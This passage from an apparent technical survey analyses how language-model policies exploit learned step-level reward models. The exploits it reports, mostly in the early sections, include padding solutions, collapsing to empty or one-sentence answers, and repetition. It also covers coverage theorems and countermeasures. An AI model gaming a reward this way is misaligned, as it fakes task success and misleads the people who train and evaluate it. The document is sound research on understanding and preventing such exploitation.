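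When the step scores were added up, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30% on the five tests, compared with 39.5% before any training. The same happened when a program also checked the answers to a tenth of the problems.

Their explanation concerns steps in which the model plans its approach. Suppose two planning steps score 1 each and a wrong calculation then scores −0.8. With a plain sum, each step is credited with its own score plus all later scores, so the first step gets 1.2, the second gets 0.2, and the calculation gets −0.8. The update makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, even though the answer is wrong, and after enough updates the model only plans.

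Cheng and colleagues instead define the value of a solution as its lowest step score. In the example, all three steps get −0.8. In general, every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get 0. To do this with standard software, they multiply each score by a weight:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i .$$

With their setting of $T=0.1$, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so adding up the weighted scores gives approximately the minimum.

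Training on the minimum was stable for at least 200 updates. The best saved version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% over five tests when trained on step scores alone, 48.3% when trained on answer checks alone, and 53.3% when trained on step scores plus answer checks for a tenth of the problems. Most of the combined method's lead over checks alone comes from one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% compared with 60.0%. Over the other four tests, the averages are about 46% and 45%. The other two base models also did better with the combination, by 2.7 and 3.8 points over all five tests.

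But taking the minimum step reward only postponed exploitation when nobody checked the answers. At update 270, the step reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The language model had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step from the text up to that point, so its score for a harmless opening doesn't depend on whether a solution follows. The language model can't raise the minimum by adding steps, but it can by leaving out difficult ones.

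The researchers found another exploit when they changed the baseline they subtract from the rewards. One version penalised solutions with more steps, so the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step.

Checking answers did not fully prevent exploitation either. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and again checked a tenth of the answers. At update 361, long and highly repetitive solutions began to reach correct final answers, and the checker accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates. They tried giving such solutions no credit, but the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

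### Exploits that don't need a sum

*ScalePRM* (2025), which trains step-reward models without known answers by using more computation for verification, reports that policies can exploit averages too. Its total reward weights the average step score at 40% and a verdict on the solution at 60%. During training, the reward and the number of steps rose steadily. Padding raises an average if the added steps score above it. For example, if two steps score 1 and 0, adding eight trivial steps that score 1 raises the average from 0.5 to 0.9.

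With a different rule for combining the scores and no penalty based on the number of steps, the policy shortened its solutions to a single step. In a third setting, it failed to solve the given problem, then added another problem with its solution. The reward model gave the whole text the maximum score, an error that dividing credit more accurately among the steps couldn't have corrected.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on step scores without checking the answers. They used two published reward models, and the paper describes what each one predicts but not where its labels came from. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success after each step, and the reward for a solution was its score at the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B predicts where the first error occurs, and the reward was the lowest step score. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct,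 trained on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult math competition.

With the Skywork model, the learned reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero and never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, saying that it would now solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so its lowest step score is perfect.

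To find out what the Skywork policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy hardly changed.

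The accuracy figures can't show much of a decline, because a model that solves almost no AIME problems at the start has very little accuracy to lose. The Skywork run shows that the learned reward can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but not that the policy gave up true reward to get it. In separate tests, the researchers edited solutions and searched for text that inflates the scores, and they found that the two reward models have different weaknesses.

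### A reward that is never positive

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, provide the cleanest comparison, because they trained several kinds of reward model on the same data. The labels come from *Math-Shepherd* and so from sampled continuations. One reward model classifies steps as correct or incorrect, as in the work of Gao and colleagues. Another, called PQM, learns to rank the steps of a solution. A third, the researchers' own, estimates the probability $h_t$ that step $t$ makes the first fatal mistake, given that all earlier steps were sound. Its reward is

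$$r_t=\ln(1-h_t).$$

The reward for step $t$ is $\log(1-h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the estimated probability that the step makes a fatal mistake, given that no earlier step did. This reward is never positive, and the rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is free of fatal mistakes. If three steps each have $h_t=0.05$, their rewards total −0.15. Adding thirty useless steps with $h_t=0.01$ lowers the total to −0.46. If each step instead earned $1-h_t$, the same padding would raise the total from 2.85 to 32.55.

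The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of these rewards without checking answers. With either the classifier or PQM, the reward rose quickly, the solutions became long and repetitive, and accuracy fell. Training remained stable with the third reward model. The model trained on it averaged 48.5% on six sets of competition problems, compared with 36.9% for the classifier and 36.6% for PQM. A model trained only on answer checks averaged 43.7%, but part of its gap with the 48.5% model comes from AIME 2024, which has just 30 problems.

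Zhang and colleagues justify their reward as potential-based shaping, but their potential, the logarithm of the estimated success probability, isn't zero at the end of an episode, so the usual guarantee doesn't apply. When nobody checks the answers, the policy maximises only this estimate. Stopping early could therefore still increase the reward, as it did under the minimum, because a single harmless sentence should have $h_t$ close to 0 and a reward close to 0, the highest possible. The researchers report no such collapse, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

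### Step rewards that keep learning

The studies discussed so far kept the reward model fixed while the policy trained. PRIME, by Cui and colleagues, instead keeps updating its token rewards from whole-answer labels. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, each update uses only questions with both right and wrong answers. If the policy starts padding its answers in a way that makes them wrong, the padded answers become negative examples in the same round.

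In tests by Cheng and colleagues, a published PRIME model averaged 48.9%, close to the 48.3% for their own model trained with answer checks alone. This indicates that PRIME's step rewards did no lasting harm, but not that they helped much.

Liu and colleagues also learn step rewards only from whole-trajectory labels, for agents that shop online or solve a box-pushing puzzle. As training went on, step rewards and task rewards both rose and the agents needed fewer turns, which is the opposite of padding. On WebShop, the shopping task, PRIME did about as well at first, but its performance then stopped improving and fluctuated sharply.

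One reason why these agents don't gain from extra turns may lie in the reward for a turn, $\beta\ln(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{old}})$, which compares the reward model $\pi_\phi$ with the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that wrote the turn. Averaged over everything that this policy might write in a given situation, the reward is

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\phi(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\phi)\le 0 ,$$

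where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative. The policy can't earn a positive average reward by continuing to act as it already does. If it learns to write a well-rewarded turn more often, the denominator grows in the next round and the reward for that turn shrinks. PRIME divides by a fixed reference model instead, so the same limit applies only to text that the reference model would itself write.

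Liu and colleagues say that adding step rewards to the advantages, rather than to the task reward, prevents speculative exploitation, because final success then limits the credit for single turns. In a single run on WebShop, adding the step rewards directly to the task reward gave a success rate of 81.3%, compared with 89.1% for their method. Training on the task reward alone gave 76.6%, so the direct addition still helped, and there is no sign that the agents exploited the step rewards.

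### What separates the exploited runs from the others?

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists faulty credit assignment as one source of reward hacking among others, such as distribution shift and a bias towards certain lengths. The experiments above differ in several respects at once.

| Training run | Step labels | How step scores combine | Reward model | Answers checked | Exploitation |
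|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, plain | Sampled continuations | Sum | Fixed | All | Padding |
| Gao and colleagues, Clip and Delta | Sampled continuations | Bounded sum | Fixed | All | None reported |
| Cheng and colleagues, sum | Human | Sum | Fixed | None or 10% | Collapse at update 25 |
| Cheng and colleagues, minimum | Human | Minimum | Fixed | None | Empty answers at update 270 |
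| Cheng and colleagues, minimum with checks | Human | Minimum | Fixed | 10% | None in the main run |
| Tiwari and colleagues, Skywork | Not stated | Last score | Fixed | None | Style |
| Tiwari and colleagues, Qwen | Not stated | Minimum | Fixed | None | One empty sentence |
| Zhang and colleagues, classifier and PQM | Sampled continuations | Sum | Fixed | None | Repetition |
| Zhang and colleagues, own reward | Sampled continuations | Sum, never positive | Fixed | None | None reported |
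| PRIME | Whole answers | Sum | Updated | All | None reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Whole trajectories | Separate credit per turn | Updated | All | None reported |

The source of the labels doesn't explain the pattern. Policies exploited rewards learned from human step labels as well as rewards learned from sampled continuations, and two studies stopped the exploitation without changing the labels.

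Whether a policy learns to pad and repeat steps depends mainly on how the step scores are combined into the total reward. Gao and colleagues kept the reward model and the answer checks the same and changed only how the scores were combined, which raised accuracy from 11.2% to above 30%. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with their minimum, which delayed the collapse from update 25 to update 270. Answer checks do little to prevent padding, because a padded solution can still be correct and an unlimited sum eventually exceeds any fixed bonus for a correct answer.

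Empty answers are a different problem. They appeared when answers were scored by their minimum step reward, which gives no extra reward for length, and only in runs without checks. An empty answer always fails a check, which is probably why checking a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent them in Cheng and colleagues' main run.

The table can't show how much updating the reward model helps, because both methods that update it also rely on a verdict for every new trajectory. In the social conversations that Liu and colleagues also used, that verdict is a language model's rating, so a higher rating could mean either that the agents achieved more or that they learned what the rater scores highly.

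The table also has no run in which a policy trained on a fixed reward learned from whole answers alone, the case closest to the subject of this report. Zhang and colleagues ran a search experiment that is similar. They trained the implicit reward model of Yuan and colleagues, which needs only whole-answer labels, on the same data as the other reward models. They then kept it fixed and used it for beam search, in which a language model writes several partial solutions, keeps those with the highest scores and extends them. A wider search selects more strongly for high scores, much as longer training does.

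Widening the search from 8 to 100 candidates with Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 38.7% to 34.1% under the implicit rewards, but barely changed it under the step classifier (39.7% to 39.5%). With reward models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the wider search lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 52.6% under the implicit rewards but raised it from 55.7% to 60.1% under the classifier. These figures are averages over three runs.

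Whole-answer labels may leave the scores of single steps poorly determined, which would explain why a wider search finds higher-scoring but worse solutions. But the evidence is limited. Zhang and colleagues built this version themselves as a competitor to their own method, and Yuan and colleagues had found implicit rewards slightly better than rollout labels at choosing among finished solutions. The two results are compatible if the implicit rewards rank complete answers well but partial ones badly. Training a policy on the same fixed rewards, with and without answer checks, would be a more direct test.

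## How much data would rule exploitation out?

An experiment can show that a policy exploited a learned reward, but a run without exploitation is weak evidence about the next one. A theorem can give more assurance. Suppose that for every policy the agent might adopt, the learned return is within $\Delta$ of the true return:

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\Delta .$$

Any policy change that raises the learned return then lowers the true return by less than $2\Delta$, if at all. An agent that maximises the learned return gets a true return within $2\Delta$ of the best possible. The number of labelled trajectories needed to make $\Delta$ small depends mainly on how well they cover the trained policy's behaviour.

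### Coverage by step and by trajectory

Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the labelled data and $\pi$ the trained policy. Write $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ for the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $d^\pi(\tau)$ for the probability that it produces the whole trajectory $\tau$. Theorists measure coverage with two ratios, which they call concentrability coefficients:

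$$C_{\text{step}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^\mu_h(s,a)},\qquad C_{\text{traj}}=\max_\tau\frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^\mu(\tau)} .$$

A high coefficient means poor coverage. It is infinite if the trained policy does something that never occurs in the data.

Suppose a car passes 20 forks in a row, and the two roads at each fork soon rejoin. In the labelled drives the driver tossed a coin at every fork, while the trained policy always goes left. Each left turn occurs in half of the labelled drives and in all of the policy's drives, so $C_{\text{step}}=2$. But the all-left route occurs in only one in $2^{20}$ labelled drives, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is about a million. The step coefficient cannot exceed the trajectory coefficient, because the probability of a step is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that contain it.

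If raters had scored every turn separately, step coverage would clearly be enough, since each left turn would have a score in half of the drives. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that step coverage can also be enough with one score per drive, even without trajectory coverage, which is probably missing here because nobody has scored the all-left route.

### Why correct totals can be enough

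Their theorem concerns $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, each labelled with its total reward. The true total is always between 0 and 1, and least squares picks $\hat r$ from a finite set $\mathcal R$ of candidates that includes the true reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\,\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

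where $\lesssim$ hides a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories. In the example with the forks, having $C_{\text{step}}$ in this formula instead of $C_{\text{traj}}$ reduces the required number by a factor of about 500,000.

The theorem assumes that the policy that produced the data is memoryless, meaning that its choice in a state doesn't depend on how it got there. This assumption is why the theorem doesn't conflict with the parcel robot example, in which the learned reward matched every total but still had large errors at single steps.

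Suppose $\hat r$ gives the right total for every trajectory that $\mu$ can produce. Because $\mu$ is memoryless, any way of reaching a state $s$ can precede any way of continuing from it. If two ways of reaching $s$ have accumulated errors $p$ and $p'$, and some continuation has an error of $q$, then both totals are right only if $p+q=0$ and $p'+q=0$. So $p=p'$, and the error accumulated by the time the agent reaches $s$ is a single number $p(s)$, whichever path it took. The error of a covered step from $s$ to $s'$ must then be

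$$e(s,a)=p(s')-p(s),$$

with $p$ equal to zero at the start and the end. This is potential-based shaping, so the errors cancel along every path made of covered steps.

In the 20-fork example, exact scores for 21 drives determine the return of all 1,048,576 routes. One drive goes right at every fork, and each of the other 20 goes left at just one fork, a different one each time. Subtracting the all-right score from each of the other scores gives the effect of one left turn. Adding the effects of a route's left turns to the all-right score gives that route's return.

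With unlimited data the cancellation is unsurprising, because a memoryless $\mu$ would eventually produce every path made of covered steps. What Jia and colleagues add is a proof that approximately right totals on common paths also limit the error on paths too rare to have appeared. Given the state at some step, a memoryless policy makes what came before independent of what follows, so the variances of the two accumulated errors add:

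$$\mathrm{Var}\big[e(\tau)\mid s\big]=\mathrm{Var}\big[e_{\text{before}}\mid s\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big[e_{\text{after}}\mid s\big].$$

If the totals are nearly right, both variances must be small in most of the states that $\mu$ visits. The exceptions are rare under $\mu$, and the new policy reaches them at most $C_{\text{step}}$ times as often. The proof then follows a path from step to step and lets the small remaining errors add up, which produces the powers of $H$:

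$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[e(\tau)^2\big]\;\lesssim\;H^3\,C_{\text{step}}\;\mathbb E_\mu\big[e(\tau)^2\big].$$

The theorem is useful for learning which kinds of data matter, but much less useful for deciding how many labels to buy, because the constants in its proof are so large. With ten steps, a step coefficient of 2, a million candidate rewards and 95% confidence, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require about 400 billion labelled trajectories. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots successfully with 700 comparisons.

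The coefficient must also be small for every policy that training might produce, because the developer doesn't know in advance which policy will have the highest return under the frozen reward model.

### Two drivers who never change roads

If the data don't come from a memoryless policy, good step coverage may not help at all. Suppose a driver takes road a or road b to a halfway town, then chooses again between an a road and a b road to the destination. The state in the town doesn't record how the driver arrived. Half of the labelled drives come from a driver who always chooses a, and half from one who always chooses b.

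Let the true rewards be 0 for a and 1 for b on the first stretch, and 1 for a and 0 for b on the second. Let the learned rewards be the opposite on both stretches.

| Route | In the data? | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then a | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| b, then b | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| a, then b | No | 0 | 2 |
| b, then a | No | 2 | 0 |

The learned reward fits every labelled drive, but it ranks the truly worst route first and the truly best route last. Each road appears in half of the data, so the step coefficient for any route is at most 2, and labelling more drives by the same two people would change nothing.

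A memoryless driver who chose each road half the time would change roads on half of the drives. A single score for such a drive corrects the reward. The two mixed routes together use the same four stretches of road as the two unmixed ones, so if b followed by a scores 2, then a followed by b must be worth $1+1-2=0$.

Datasets that combine several agents' behaviour are common. Metz and colleagues, for example, took their segments from many stages of earlier agents' training. Even if each agent is memoryless, the combined data need not be, because the first half of a trajectory can reveal which agent produced it and so what that agent will do next.

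The combination is harmless if one of the agents explored enough. If a share $w$ of the labelled trajectories comes from one memoryless policy, the mean squared error on that share is at most $1/w$ times the overall error, so the guarantee holds with that policy's step coefficient divided by $w$. If a tenth of the drives came from someone who tossed a coin at each choice, the effective coefficient would be 20. With only the two drivers above, the coefficient is infinite because neither ever takes both an a road and a b road.

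Rare deviations help in theory, but a finite dataset may not contain any. If each driver changes roads once in 100 drives on average, a dataset of 100 drives has a 37% chance of containing no changes.

### A lower bound that seems to disagree

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove that step coverage is not enough when raters compare whole trajectories, even if the true reward is a sum of step rewards. This seems to contradict the result of Jia and colleagues. For any step coefficient $C$ above 1, there is an environment and dataset on which every algorithm has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times $\min(C-1,\,1)$. This bound doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, so more of the same data cannot bring the shortfall below it.

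For coefficients of 2 or more, the proof uses a single state and two actions, and only the last two steps matter. The data contain only two trajectories. In one, the agent takes action 2 and then action 1, and in the other it takes them in the opposite order. Under one candidate reward, action 1 earns 1 at each of these steps and action 2 earns 0. Under the other, action 2 earns 1 and action 1 earns 0. Both trajectories are worth 1 under both candidates, so either trajectory is equally likely to be preferred, and the comparisons can't show which candidate is correct. The best policy takes action 1 twice under the first candidate and action 2 twice under the second. Whatever policy an algorithm chooses, its shortfalls from the best policy under the two candidates add up to 2.

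This is the two-driver example with the action names swapped at the last step. A memoryless policy could not have produced the data, because in a single state it chooses its last two actions independently and so would sometimes take action 1 twice. That trajectory is worth 2 under one candidate and 0 under the other, so comparing it with either labelled trajectory would distinguish the two candidates.

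The two results therefore differ because Jia and colleagues assume a memoryless data policy. They don't discuss the lower bound, but their proof relies on this assumption wherever it splits a trajectory at a state. Using comparisons instead of scores doesn't explain the difference. Exact scores would be just as uninformative in Zhan and colleagues' example, and Jia and colleagues extend their theorem to Bradley–Terry comparisons.

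Zhan and colleagues conclude that learning from trajectory comparisons is intrinsically harder than learning from step rewards, and that step coverage could suffice only with further assumptions, for example about the structure of the reward. Their example already has the simplest reward structure, a sum of step rewards. The missing assumption is about how the data was generated. A developer can often control this, for instance by randomising an agent's actions while collecting the trajectories to be labelled.

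### Planning for the least favourable reward

An algorithm can also account for the uncertainty that the labels leave about the reward. It scores each policy by its lowest return under any reward function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, then picks the policy with the highest score. This approach is called pessimism.

In the two-driver example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The routes "a then b" and "b then a" could each return anything from 0 to 2, while both labelled routes are certain to return 1. A pessimistic algorithm therefore chooses a labelled route. It avoids the worst route, which has the highest learned return, but also misses the best one.

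The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues works this way with comparisons. Comparisons give information only about differences in reward between trajectories, so the algorithm subtracts the average reward of a reference set of trajectories before looking for the worst case. If the labelled data are the reference set, a policy that copies the behaviour in the data has a difference of zero under every reward. The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest worst-case difference, so its choice is at least as good as that behaviour if the true reward is among those considered. This part of the guarantee needs no coverage condition.

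Improving on the data requires coverage. The relevant coefficient is the largest ratio, across all candidate rewards, of a reward's error on the policy one hopes to match to its typical error on the labelled pairs. If the candidates include every possible reward for whole trajectories, this coefficient can be as large as the square root of the trajectory coefficient. It can be much smaller with fewer candidates, such as weighted sums of a few known features.

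Jia and colleagues show that pessimism also helps with total scores, because the data then need to cover only the optimal policy instead of every policy that training might produce. This is enough because a policy that does well under only some of the plausible rewards has a poor worst case, so it loses to one that does well under all of them.

### What a single label per trajectory costs

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) work out how the amount of data must grow with trajectory length. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, so a trajectory of $H$ steps can earn up to $H$. Its label is a noisy score that is right on average.

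Their algorithm alternates between two operations. It evaluates the current policy with a reward and value estimates that fit the data well but value the policy as low as possible, and then makes actions with higher estimated values more likely. After many rounds, it outputs a random mixture of all the policies it has been through. If the data come from a memoryless policy and the candidate functions are rich enough, the shortfall is at most of order

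$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}(\pi^*)}{n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $C_{\text{step}}(\pi^*)$ is the coefficient of the optimal policy. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best return therefore takes about $H^4C_{\text{step}}(\pi^*)/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case, even with a coefficient of at most 2, two actions and no randomness in the environment's transitions. Adjusted to the same scale of rewards, the earlier pessimistic guarantee of Jia and colleagues grows with $H^5$.

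A rough calculation gives the same fourth power of $H$. A noisy score can vary by about $H$, so estimating one step's contribution to within $\eta$ takes about $(H/\eta)^2$ trajectories. Errors of size $\eta$ at all $H$ steps can add up to $H\eta$. Keeping this total within $\varepsilon$ requires $\eta$ to be at most $\varepsilon/H$, which takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories.

Doubling the length of a trajectory multiplies the required data by 16 for the same absolute shortfall. If the tolerated shortfall is a fixed percentage of the largest possible return, the tolerated shortfall also doubles, so the required data only quadruples. Ren and Xie find that using one label per trajectory instead of one per step increases the required data by a factor of $H$. They find the same growth for trajectory comparisons, apart from constants that depend on the preference model.

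These constants can be very large. In the comparison version of the theorem by Jia and colleagues, the error bound contains $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible return. If $V=5$, $e^{2V}$ is about 22,000, and the required number of comparisons grows with its square. Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential factor to the Bradley–Terry model, whose curve is nearly flat when one trajectory is much better than the other.

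Shorter segments reduce the amount of data needed. When an agent keeps receiving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each of $m$ segments per episode, Du and colleagues' bound on the cumulative shortfall (the regret) contains the factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$. The bound otherwise grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the number of episodes needed for a given average shortfall scales with the square of that factor. With $Hr_{\max}=20$, the square is about 485 million for one segment per episode and 7.4 for ten. If the agent observes the sum of rewards in each segment instead, the factor disappears.

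Zhan and colleagues avoid the exponential factor in another way. Their raters compare two actions in the same state, and the probability of preferring one depends on the difference between the actions' optimal advantages. The constants then depend on the largest possible advantage instead of the largest return. A 100-step drive might earn up to 100 points, while no single action loses more than 3 of them. Like the safer of the two agents in the loop experiments of Knox and colleagues, the algorithm picks the action with the highest learned advantage in each state instead of adding the advantages up. If the best action is always better than the others by a clear margin, the number of labels grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

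### When every step must succeed

Most of these guarantees require the return to be a sum. The guarantee of Zhan and colleagues for trajectory comparisons allows any reward defined over a whole trajectory, but in the worst case it then depends on trajectory coverage. Ren and Xie also consider a task that counts as a success only if every step succeeds:

$$R(\tau)=\prod_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h),\qquad r_h\in\{0,1\}.$$

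One proof shows that any algorithm may need on the order of $2^H$ labelled trajectories to learn anything useful, even with deterministic transitions and a constant step coefficient.

Suppose a combination lock has 20 two-position switches, each with one correct position, and the data come from setting every switch at random. Each switch is correct in half of the attempts, so the step coefficient is 2. But only about one attempt in a million opens the lock, and all failures have the same label. If the score were instead the number of correct switches, a modest number of attempts would reveal the combination, because we could compare the average score with a switch up to the average with it down.

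Some of the judgements described earlier have this form. Under the Atari contractors' rule about a single frame of the player dying, a clip could be good only if every frame was. A mathematical proof is correct only if every step is. In practice, the data usually contain more successes than in the lock example. For example, if each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, 36% of attempts succeed. Ren and Xie therefore define two coefficients that measure how much information about the step rewards remains when they are combined, and show that learning takes a manageable amount of data when both are small.

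### Measuring steps by finishing the task

If a developer can restart the task from any step and check how it ends, they can use those outcomes as well as segment totals to estimate step rewards. Rollout labels for language models use this approach.

Let $\rho$ be the policy that finishes the task from each step. Its Q-function $Q^\rho(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ and then following $\rho$, and its advantage function $A^\rho(s,a)$ is that value minus the expected return from $s$ under $\rho$. Jia and colleagues use a known identity to show that, if an agent treats $A^\rho$ as its reward, the expected total for any policy $\pi$ is

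$$J_{A^\rho}(\pi)=J(\pi)-J(\rho).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the order of all policies stays the same for any $\rho$, however poor. Knox and colleagues had considered only the optimal advantage.

Using $Q^\rho$ as the reward can change the best policy, because each Q-value already includes expected future rewards, so summing Q-values counts those rewards more than once. In an example from Jia and colleagues, an agent first goes north or south, which earns nothing. It then chooses between two actions, which earn 1 and 0 in the north and ⅔ and ½ in the south. The policy $\rho$ goes north, but in either place it would take the action that earns less.

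| Agent's choices | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, then the better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| South, then the better action | ⅔ | ½ + ⅔ = 1⅙ | ½ + ⅙ = ⅔ |

Going north has a Q-value of 0 only because $\rho$ would not collect the reward available there. An agent that adds up Q-values goes south and loses a third of the best return. The advantages add up to the true returns in this example because $\rho$ earns nothing.

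For language models, the theorem supports Yuan and colleagues' choice to reward the change in the soft label from one step to the next rather than the label itself. This change estimates an advantage because the text after one step is the state in which the next step begins.

The estimates still need data that covers the steps the agent visits. If the learned advantages have a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the steps from which rollouts started, the agent can lose up to $2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, in addition to any loss from imperfect training. Here $C$ is the largest step coefficient of any policy relative to those steps. A developer who estimates advantages on old trajectories and then freezes them has the same problem as before when the agent moves to steps those trajectories don't cover.

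### A low average error

Developers usually check a reward model by its error on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a policy with low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model with that error leads to a policy with high regret.

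Both statements can be true because how low the error must be depends on the data. Suppose a reward model is right on every step except one, which makes up 0.1% of the data and whose reward it overestimates by 1. Its average error on the data is 0.001. If the agent can repeat that step throughout a 1,000-step episode, the model overestimates the episode's return by 1,000.

More generally, if the rarest step makes up a fraction $q$ of the data, an average error of $\varepsilon$ allows an error of up to $\varepsilon/q$ on that step. With a million equally common steps, keeping every error below 0.01 would require an average error below 0.00000001. This agrees with Jia and colleagues' theorem, in which a low error on the data limits the error elsewhere only in proportion to coverage. It also explains how Tien and colleagues' reward models could predict more than 92% of unseen comparisons correctly,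 yet the robots trained with them failed.

### Where practice departs from the theorems

Those robots violated the coverage condition because almost no labelled trajectory had the spoon behind the person's head. The trained policy's step coefficient was therefore huge or infinite, and more labels from the same source would not have made the guarantee apply. Training makes such failures more likely than a dataset's average coverage would suggest. An agent that searches for high learned reward tends to find steps whose reward the model overestimates, and overestimates are most likely where the model has little data.

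The theorems also assume that the true reward is one of the candidates. There may be no correct per-step reward if raters judge clips by their worst moment, as in the earlier near-miss example, or if the state omits whether an agent has a key. More data would then reduce only part of the error.

Jia and colleagues and Ren and Xie study labels for complete trajectories that start from one fixed state, but developers often use clips from the middle of an episode. The theorems also assume that the computer finds the best-fitting reward and, for the pessimistic methods, the policy with the best worst case. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding this policy is generally hard, and they suggest an approximation that their guarantee does not directly cover.

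Language models are furthest from the favourable case. Once two answers differ, they never share a state again, so there is only one way to reach each state, and the argument about combining different beginnings and endings does not help. Jia and colleagues note that when each token is a step, the step coefficient essentially becomes the trajectory coefficient, because the last state contains the whole answer. If training makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the coefficient for that answer is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000.

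Their main conclusion, that learning from totals is not much harder than learning from step labels, remains formally true for language models. But the guarantee for step labels contains the same coefficient, so both guarantees are weak. A reward model that treats similar texts alike could do much better than this worst case. The coefficient of Zhan and colleagues allows for that, because it depends on which rewards the model can represent. But calculating it for a neural network would mean searching all those rewards for the one that fits the labelled answers well and is most wrong about the new ones.

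## Which countermeasures reduce exploitation, and at what cost?

A developer who can't calculate whether the labels cover the trained policy's behavior can still observe that behavior and label it. Some fixes that take fewer resources address only rewards that accumulate over long episodes. Developers can clip step scores or use their differences or minimums, and they can add absorbing-state transitions to handle a constant added to every step. The countermeasures below also address other errors, but each requires labels or computation, or reduces how much the agent can improve.

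### New labels on the current policy

In a simple enough setting, relabelling must eventually stop exploitation. Suppose the reward consists of $d$ unknown numbers, nothing is random, and the reward model fits every score exactly. If a trained policy's learned return is wrong, its count vector lies outside the span of the labelled vectors, so scoring its trajectory adds an independent equation, which can happen at most $d$ times. In the parcel robot example, one more score was enough. A neural network has far more degrees of freedom, however, and every round requires new labels and more training.

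New labels help when existing ones don't determine which steps earned the reward, and when the policy behaves in ways the reward model hasn't seen. They don't help when raters misread what they see, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. In Atari experiments, new labels made the drops in score temporary, but 50 rounds of new labels failed to fix the rewards that Tien and colleagues studied.

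*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests a baseline that follows the 2017 loop with preferences between whole trajectories. As preferences accumulated, this baseline and other competing methods often oscillated or got worse, because a small change in the reward can greatly change the resulting policy's performance. A developer who never sees the true return can't tell which round produced a good policy.

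### Choosing segments that separate steps

A label is most useful if it distinguishes between rewards that fit all the earlier labels. One way to get such labels is to have raters compare segments on which an ensemble of reward networks disagrees. Suppose three networks fit the parcel data perfectly but reward a pick-up with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. All three score "pick up, deliver" at 1 and predict that it beats "idle, idle" with probability 0.73, so there is no reason to send that pair to a rater. They score "pick up, pick up" at 0.2, 1 and 1.8, which gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.73 and 0.86 against "idle, idle". The software sends this pair to a rater, whose answer gives direct evidence about the pick-up reward that the earlier labels left undetermined.

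Choosing queries by disagreement has two weak points. First, if the robot always delivers what it picks up and the clips always start with a pick-up, the informative segment never appears among the candidates. Moving the clip boundaries would help, without requiring new trajectories. Second, the networks may agree by accident. If all three learn the smallest rewards that fit, each gives a pick-up 0.5, so they don't disagree even though the labels don't determine this value. That may be one reason choosing queries by disagreement sometimes did worse than random choice in 2017.

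### Repairing a reward that someone wrote by hand

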